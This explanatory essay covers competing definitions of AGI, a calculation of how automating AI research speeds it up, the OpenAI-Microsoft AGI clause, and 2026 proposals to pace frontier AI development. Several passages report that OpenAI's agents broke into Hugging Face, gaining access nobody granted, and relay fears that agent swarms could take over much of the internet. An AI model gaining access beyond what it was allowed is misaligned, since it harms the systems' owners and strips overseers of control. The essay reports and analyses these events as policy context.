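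OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that these levels separate depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). On such a scale, a system can approach AGI gradually, by gaining depth or breadth, so AGI need not arrive on a particular date.

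*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes a way to score AI systems against that standard. The score covers ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, taken from a detailed model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. AGI requires all 100 points. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

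Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt both co-authored this definition of AGI, but Marcus denies that the singularity has begun, while Schmidt says that AI is already improving itself. Agreeing on what AGI means evidently did not settle that argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition does not specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it, whereas OpenAI's definition requires a high degree of autonomy.

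Forecasters need questions that somebody can settle, so they often choose narrower tests. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

GPT-6 Astra almost certainly meets that standard. It solved every problem in Epoch's hardest mathematics set, and much older models already did well on graduate-level science questions. But Astra does not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter. In October, a month after its release, OpenAI's research agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours, and most valuable work is less suited to AI than the research those agents do.

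| Definition | What AGI must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus parity question | Match people on exam questions in three subjects | Almost certainly passes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100 across ten abilities | Fails if it cannot keep learning after training |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Fails |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Fails without a body |

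AI can score highly on exams while completing very little work. The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real computer-based projects from professions such as architecture and video game development. In late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety, the best agent could fully automate 2.5 per cent of them, although AI already scored highly on many standard tests. Those agents were much weaker than Astra, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

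### The case against a decisive moment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in May 2025 that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and whose use affected the war at once. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and that its effects will not be immediate.

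Narayanan and Kapoor think every kind of definition of AGI has a serious flaw. OpenAI's definition depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can reveal. A definition based on benchmarks is easy to check, but developers can build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful. Other definitions require AI to truly understand the world, but nobody knows how to observe understanding inside a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only after seeing what it had done.

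A capability also has little economic effect until people use it. Companies have to design products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments may have to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. They add that when AI makes a task cheap, people move to tasks that it cannot yet do. What counts as "most economically valuable work" therefore changes as AI improves.

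Uneven abilities make a single moment of reaching AGI even less likely. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, although people can solve all of the test's puzzles. People who use the same model for different work can reasonably disagree about whether it is nearly AGI. But a weakness can disappear quickly. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same test a few months later. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90. One advance in memory could then make it AGI, although it already had the other nine abilities.

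The argument about delay is weakest inside AI companies, because they use the technology they develop. Anthropic can give a new model to its own engineers without finding customers or waiting for a regulator, and Claude took over most of the company's coding in little more than a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that risk depends on an AI system's power, meaning what people let it do, as well as its capability. They expect companies to have good business reasons to supervise AI. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against this argument, because OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. Better security might have stopped the agents, but the need for it rose with their capability, so people cannot treat power and capability as separate.

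Their position allows for one kind of discontinuity, recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because researchers also need computing power and real-world data, and tend to concentrate on popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they want an early-warning system for recursive self-improvement. They write that AGI definitions don't provide one, because we could have AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* similarly argues that the important question is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, whatever people call it.

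### When the last human task disappears

A threshold could matter a great deal in AI research even if AI approaches it smoothly. Suppose people must still do a share h of the work on a project, measured by the time it took before AI, and AI does everything else instantly. The project then takes h of its former time, so the speed-up is:

1/h

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The last column of the table adds a bottleneck by assuming that a tenth of the original time was spent waiting for computing power and that AI cannot shorten the wait.

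| Human share | Time for a 100-week project | Speed-up | Speed-up with the computing wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 weeks | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 20 weeks | 5 times | 3.3 times |
| 5% | 5 weeks | 20 times | 6.7 times |
| 1% | 1 week | 100 times | 9.1 times |
| 0% | None | No limit | 10 times |

Without the wait, automating the first 80 per cent of the work makes research five times as fast. Cutting the human share from 5 to 1 per cent also multiplies the speed by five, though it automates only another 4 per cent of the work.

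If the human share falls by ten percentage points a year, from 100 per cent at the start, the speed-up after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t). This is the same singular curve as in the earlier example with r = 2. Research is only twice as fast after five years, but a hundred times as fast shortly before the tenth. A steady fall in the human share to zero produces this curve without any feedback loop. A graph of AI's share of the work would show a straight line even as the pace of research grew without limit.

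The best reason to think that AGI might matter more than the rates of change before it is that AGI could remove the final bottleneck. The last tasks left to people will probably be those that need broad judgement, such as noticing that a result is wrong for a reason nobody expected, and an AI with that breadth could take them over.

The threshold that matters for the rate of change is the full automation of AI research, which could come before or after AGI. An AI could do all of that research and still lose points on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test because it can't follow a musical rhythm. A system that matched a well-educated adult might still depend on human researchers, because few well-educated adults could direct research at a leading AI company.

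The calculation also assumes that human and AI steps follow one another and that nobody rearranges the work. A company could move people from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If twice as many people could do the remaining human work in half the time, a 20 per cent share would allow a tenfold speed-up instead of a fivefold one. It could also rely less on judgement by running ten experiments instead of asking an expert to pick the best one. Both changes would bring more of the gain forward and make the final step less abrupt.

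Running all ten experiments requires more computing power, which the company may lack. With the waiting time given in the table, removing the last 5 per cent of human work raises the speed-up from 6.7 to 10 times, which is a large gain but not an explosion.

The human share may not fall in a straight line either. If it halves every year because the remaining tasks are the hardest, the speed-up only doubles every year and people never leave the process entirely. A hundredfold speed-up would not by itself guarantee that progress kept accelerating, because that depends on how strong the feedback loop is.

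### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to a financial definition, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

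This test is more precise than the charter, but it measures earning potential rather than generality. A very profitable system for placing advertisements might pass without being general, while a highly capable general system might fail because competitors forced prices down. The word "able" also makes the test a forecast, since somebody has to judge what a system could earn before it has earned it.

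In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but both Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies had tried a profit test and an expert panel before settling on fixed dates.

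### Safety rules that use speed

AI companies' safety frameworks define some of their thresholds by the pace of research, which avoids the need to define AGI. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the highest level of risk from self-improvement. The model can work as a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. Anthropic uses a lower threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

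A speed threshold covers any danger that works through fast research, including one that no test of general intelligence would detect. But confirming that the threshold has been crossed takes time. If research runs at five times its 2024 pace and OpenAI waits three months to be sure, AI will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule applies. The first criterion could give an earlier warning if people can agree on what a superhuman research scientist is.

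Speed is also hard to measure accurately enough to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's range for Anthropic's recent acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8, so a threshold of two falls well inside it. A company could also cross the threshold just by hiring people and buying chips. It might still need more safety work, because its models would improve just as quickly.

### Proposals to govern the pace

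On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

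As thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Their request therefore doesn't depend on whether the singularity has begun. Somebody who thought an explosion was ten years away could still sign the letter, because building a way to verify what companies in several countries are doing may take years.

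The US government could already hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither measure set a pace for the whole field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies find it hard to coordinate a slowdown themselves. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that does so alone loses ground to the rest. Each therefore keeps going, even if all of them would be better off with an enforceable agreement.

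In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

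Outsiders can check the second reason more easily than the first, because the attack happened and METR investigated it. But the public capability indices had not shown a clear second acceleration by September, and the best evidence for one came from inside Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. He was not proposing to halt training.

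Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. He cares about the pace because he expects dangerous thresholds ahead. A slower pace gives people more time before each one, and how much that helps depends on how they use it.

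His second essay, in November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. The speed limit would add a wait to each turn of the feedback loop. In the calculation with h, this wait acts like time that AI cannot remove, so it would limit the speed-up even after AI could do all the research.

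Some critics object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for customers and investors can produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Those shares were trading by November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the company's new delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delays to cost Anthropic much. Karpf's objection is a good reason for governments to set the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them, because a rule that suits the leader may also make everyone safer.

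Others doubt that the rules would work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid in them. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi argues that evaluators at the AI companies do not get the full access that was promised, because the companies also want to protect trade secrets. He adds that Amodei gives no reason for his claim that people can build advanced AI safely. If that claim is wrong, extra time would only postpone the danger.

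Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue at its usual speed, with companies withholding new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but it would not slow the feedback loop if researchers inside the companies kept using those models.

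Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks a slowdown is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The ban again depends on a threshold, so lawmakers would have to define it, and somebody would have to recognise that a system would cross it before building that system. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

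The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei made this reaction more likely by proposing tighter controls on chips for China alongside cooperation, though he argues that without those controls a slowdown would let China take the lead.

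### Waiting for a moment or acting on a rate

Governments that wait for AGI may act much too late. Suppose a government starts work on a law only when experts agree that AGI exists, and needs a year to pass it. If AI research is by then moving five times as fast as before, the law will arrive after what used to be five years of progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

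The experts might also never agree. Depending on which definition in the table it used, a government could have declared the same system AGI in 2026 or refused to.

Acting on a measured rate has the opposite problem, because noisy measurements cause false alarms. Suppose AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, and a rule takes effect when the estimate reaches 2. If the estimates have a typical error of 0.3, close to METR's, each has about a 16 per cent chance of triggering the rule by mistake. With four independent estimates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50 per cent. Requiring two estimates in a row of at least 2 lowers that chance to about 7 per cent, but a government would then learn of a real doubling at least three months later.

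A false alarm is harmful. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die who would have lived without the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rival outside the agreement could also catch up, and after several false alarms people might ignore a real one.

The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the response. One high estimate is enough to justify sending in more evaluators or asking companies how long each cycle of their feedback loop takes, because these measures are cheap and easy to reverse. Stopping a large training run for months should require repeated estimates, or a test in which a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Governments can build the tools requested in the July letter before they have either kind of evidence.
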